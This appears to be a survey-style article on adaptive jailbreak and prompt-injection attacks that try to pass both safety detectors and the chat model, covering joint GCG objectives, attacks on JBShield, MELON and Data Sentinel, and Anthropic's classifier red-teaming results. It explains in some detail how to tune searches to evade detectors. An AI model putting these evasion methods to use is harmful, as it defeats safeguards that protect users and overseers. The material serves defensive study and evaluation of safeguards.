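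False alarms could be a more serious problem for text. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar and recommends looking beyond comparisons between individual queries. Many applications send the same long instruction with every request and change only a few words, so their normal traffic would look much like a search. Combining similarity with flags should help, because a run of near-identical requests that the detector keeps flagging is less likely to be innocent.

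AISI recommends this broader kind of monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because it considers its attack difficult to stop one interaction at a time. It gives no measurements of how well this works. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed defences against the attack, but AISI doesn't describe them or report how much they raise its cost.

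## Attacks that must pass the detector and move the chat model

The searches on a detector's score only had to change a classification. An attacker on a real service also needs the chat model to answer, so a suffix fails if either the detector blocks the prompt or the chat model refuses it.

Suppose an attacker has 100 suffixes, of which 80 make the chat model comply and 30 get past the detector. At most 30 can do both. At least 10 must do both, because only 20 suffixes fail on the chat model, so no more than 20 of the 30 that pass the detector can fail there. If the two outcomes are independent, 24 suffixes do both, which is 80% of 30.

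The true number could be lower or higher than 24. A suffix might pass the detector by surrounding the request with so much unrelated text that the chat model also fails to recognise it, which would move the number towards 10. If both systems share a weakness, such as the one to indirect wording in Karne's tests, the number would move towards 30. Multiplying a success rate from one study by an evasion rate from another therefore gives only a guess about the whole service.

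### The joint objective

An attacker with white-box access to both networks can search for suffixes that do both jobs. The usual way is to minimise a weighted sum of the likelihood objective *L* and the detector objective *D*:

*J*(*s*) = *L*(*s*) + λ × *D*(*s*)

The attacker chooses the weight λ. When λ is zero, the search is ordinary GCG, and when it is very large, the search is nearly a search on the detector alone. The algorithm is the same, except that each exact evaluation runs both networks. If the networks use different tokenizers, the attacker can't simply add their gradients, but can still use one network's gradient to shortlist candidates and then rank them by the full sum.

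A suffix can fail even when the sum is low. Suppose the chat model complies when *L* is below 1, the detector passes the prompt when *D* is below 0, and λ is 1.

| Candidate | *L* | *D* | *J* | Chat model | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 | Complies | Passes |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Complies | Flags |

The search keeps B, although only A would work on the service. Doubling the weight fixes this case, because A then scores 0.5 and B scores 1.1. But at that weight, a third candidate with an *L* of 3 and a *D* of −2 would score −1 and beat both, even though the chat model would refuse it. Log-odds have no lower limit, so the search can keep lowering the sum by reducing *D* for a prompt that already passes the detector.

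One remedy is to count *D* only while it is above the threshold. With a weight of 2, A then scores 0.9, B scores 1.1 and the third candidate scores 3, so the search keeps A. The attacker should also check the two conditions separately at each step, because they can't tell from the sum alone whether a suffix meets both.

A detector that scores the answer is much harder to include, because its score depends on text that the chat model has not yet written. Computing that score exactly would require generating an answer for every candidate in the batch. Attacks on reasoning models have the same problem.

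### Adding a term for fluency

The simplest joint objective, used in *Kov* (Moss, 2024), adds the prompt's log-perplexity to GCG's loss. The extra term penalises the gibberish that a perplexity filter would flag. The chat model under attack computes both terms, so the attack needs no second network and involves only one tokenizer and one gradient.

Moss built eight-token suffixes on Vicuna-7B for five AdvBench requests. The full method also looked several swaps ahead and used feedback from GPT-3.5. Its suffixes had an average log-perplexity of 12.9, compared with 14.3 for ordinary GCG. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell from about 1.6 million to 400,000. A fluent request might have a perplexity of 20, so the suffixes were still gibberish. Moss wanted more readable suffixes and did not test them on a filter, but a filter would very probably have caught them. Jain and colleagues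 had also found it hard to lower both terms at once.

The search also preferred suffixes whose replies got a higher average score from OpenAI's moderation model, which Moss used to recognise harmful replies. A real service that ran the same model on its answers would be most likely to block those replies.

### JBShield

A detector that looks for harm rather than gibberish is a harder case for an attacker. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-evaluates one such detector, JBShield, which computes two scores from the chat model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The toxic score measures how closely the prompt's difference from harmless prompts matches the typical difference for harmful ones. The jailbreak score measures how closely the prompt's difference from plain harmful prompts matches the typical difference for known attacks.

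JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds, so it targets harmful requests that come with an attack and leaves plain harmful requests for the chat model to refuse. Its developers reported that adaptive GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B never succeeded. Derya and Sunar could not find the exact loss or the code behind that result, so they designed their own attacks.

They used 100 HarmBench requests and up to 600 search steps for each. An attack succeeded if JBShield did not flag the prompt and an automated judge from the SORRY-Bench benchmark labelled the reply unsafe. They report success as a share of the suffixes each search produced. The table converts this to successes per 100 requests because some searches produced fewer suffixes.

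| What the search lowered | Suffixes produced | Passed JBShield | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model's refusal signal | 98 | 7 | 6 |
| JBShield's jailbreak score | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| JBShield's toxic score | 94 | 94 | 47 |
| Refusal signal and toxic score | 88 | 88 | 47 |

The first two searches each worked against either the detector or the chat model and nearly always failed against the other. Suppressing refusal got only 7 of 98 prompts past the detector. Lowering the jailbreak score got every prompt past the detector in only a few steps, but none drew a harmful reply. Derya and Sunar found that ordinary GCG with a target string didn't produce suffixes that evaded JBShield.

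Derya and Sunar expected two problems with an objective that contained only JBShield's scores. Lowering either score is enough to avoid a flag, so a search that tries to lower both may waste steps on swaps that lower one and raise the other. The chat model might also keep refusing, because the objective doesn't include its reply. Both problems appeared. When they gave the two scores equal weight, successes fell from 47 to 14. When they targeted the toxic score alone, half of the suffixes that evaded JBShield still failed to draw a harmful reply.

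Their final attack, JB-GCG, therefore combined the refusal signal with the square of the toxic score. The gradient of the squared term shrinks as the score approaches zero, so the refusal signal mainly guides the search once the toxic score is low. They report a success rate of 53.4%, up from 50.0% for the toxic score alone, and conclude that combining the two goals works best.

The improvement disappears when one counts successful requests, because 53.4% of 88 suffixes and 50.0% of 94 are both 47. Three other choices of layers for the combined attack gave between 37 and 45 successes on HarmBench. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer example prompts gave between 38 and 59, so the calibration mattered more than the objective. The experiment shows convincingly that an adaptive attack breaks JBShield, but it doesn't show that the joint objective works better than one aimed only at the toxic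 score.

The search probably did so well without a term for the reply because JBShield and the chat model share a network. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. If the model refuses because it represents a request as harmful, removing that representation also removes the reason to refuse. Removing only the refusal leaves the representation of harm in place, so JBShield still detects it. A separate guard model has its own representations, so lowering its score doesn't necessarily affect the chat model in this way.

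JBShield has a second component, which changes the chat model's activations to restore the refusal instead of blocking the prompt. JB-GCG succeeded against this version on 27 of the 100 requests.

### The rebuilt defence

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the chat model's activations line up with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It compares these with the usual patterns for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. The distance accounts for how much the 15 numbers normally vary and how they vary together.

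At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 JB-GCG prompts in the test. At 1% it caught 81%. It caught 88% of ordinary GCG prompts, compared with 98% for JBShield, and only 58% of the reworded requests from PAIR. Unlike JBShield, it needs no examples of attacks for calibration.

The more important test is an attack designed for RTV, in which Derya and Sunar added a term meant to move the 15 numbers towards the harmless pattern. The better of two versions succeeded on 7% of requests and took 514.5 steps on average, 13 times as many as JB-GCG needed against JBShield. The searches suppressed refusal 95% of the time but rarely evaded RTV.

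That 7% may be weak evidence about RTV, because the added term appears to work against the attack. As printed, the term is a constant divided by the squared distance from the harmless pattern. It shrinks as the distance grows, so minimising it would push the prompt away from the harmless pattern and make the prompt easier to flag. This could be a misprint, but the smallest of the five weights the researchers tried worked best, as one would expect if the term was hindering the attack.

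Their explanation for the low rate, that suppressing refusal conflicts with looking harmless, is also hard to accept. The chat model answers harmless prompts, so it should be easier to get an answer to a request whose activations match the harmless pattern along the refusal direction. Even with a correct objective, most of these searches ran close to the limit of 600 steps. Checkpoint-GCG showed for prompt injection that GCG can fail where a better starting point would have led to a working suffix.

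### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

JBShield's history is typical. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. They had four methods available:

- gradient search, for which they used GCG
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks
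- evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts
- a competition with more than 500 human participants

Each of the 12 defences was attacked with the methods thought most likely to work against it. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Six of the defences detect prompt injection. For five of these, the researchers tested the whole system, counting an attack as successful only if the AI agent carried out the hidden instruction and the detector did not block it. The table gives the success rates for a fixed attack template and for evolutionary search with up to 800 queries. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

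| Detector | Template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Protect AI's detector halved the template's success but did little against the search, and it stopped the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise do. This detector's rates exclude some injection tasks that the attacker could not achieve, which may be why the search's 81% success rate is higher than the rate with no detector. PromptGuard barely disrupted ordinary tasks but gave almost no protection. Google's Model Armor barely affected the template, but it lowered the search's success on GPT-5 Mini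 from 75% to 56%. PIGuard was the most resistant, and it disrupted ordinary tasks about as much as Protect AI's detector.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times, since that action probably came from the hidden text. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without using any information about MELON. When the researchers gave the attacking model a description of the defence, it wrote instructions that applied only if the task was not a summary, and success rose to 95%.

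The sixth detector, Data Sentinel, prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under examination. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find text that did not stop the second model from repeating the key but made the main model do a different task, such as spam detection instead of sentiment analysis. The attack bypassed the detector in every case, and the main model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

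These results against detectors are strong, but they don't show whether GCG can beat one. Nasr and colleagues ran GCG only on RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. GCG succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning 98%. They still call current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text, because the space of prompts is huge and discrete, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the model.

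That judgement is consistent with gradient search succeeding against detectors alone. Gao's search had to change only one verdict, whereas an attack on an agent has to cause a sequence of actions without being flagged. Readable text also seems to do both more easily. An injected note saying that company policy requires a certain email gives the agent a reason to send it and contains little that a detector would flag. A request for help with a chemical weapon is harder to disguise, so the success rates for prompt injection may not carry over to detectors of harmful requests.

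### Anthropic's tests of its own system

The most extensive tests on harmful requests come from a developer, Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the company's first system of this kind, in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the chat model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers name GCG among the attacks that the answer classifier should mitigate, while the prompt classifier is meant to block attempts to disguise the answer.

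Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards.

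Nine reports still contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest one. Most studies of GCG count a single harmful answer as a success, and by that definition attackers broke the prototype many times. Anthropic chose the stricter definition because it was concerned about novices who would need reliable help with every step of a long process. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product.

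Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part of the system contributed, using a random 10% of the prompts from the exercise.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Chat model trained to refuse | 14% |
| Trained chat model and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Trained chat model, prompt classifier and answer classifier | 0.5% |

The classifiers provided nearly all of the protection. In the first row, even a model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts. The researchers think that participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the questions no longer asked for the harmful information. The joint objective has to resolve the same conflict, because changing a prompt to pass the detector can also ruin the request.

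The disguise can also make the chat model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues used graduate-level science questions to measure the effect of two attacks that split up the request and encoded the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

The usually quoted figures for Constitutional Classifiers come from a later, cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. This version blocked 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chat model. The red-teaming participants never attacked this version, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how well it blocks attackers who adapt to it.

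One incident showed why a test has to cover the whole service. The classifier correctly flagged the model's answers to a participant, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag, so the participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight questions and four systems in their 2026 report. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table shows how much computation each system uses relative to the older system with separate prompt and answer classifiers.

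| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is in compute. The final system uses less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier because its probe checks all the traffic and sends only about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find and did not answer all eight questions.

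The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system had been as easy to break as the oldest one, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This estimate treats queries as independent, but an attacker refines one idea over many attempts. The systems also protected different chat models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

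The participants did not have the weights of the classifiers or Claude, so they could not run a gradient search on a joint objective. A suffix search would have had to use transfer from other models or the system's responses. The tests are therefore good evidence about attacks by skilled people with ordinary access, but only indirect evidence about GCG. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.
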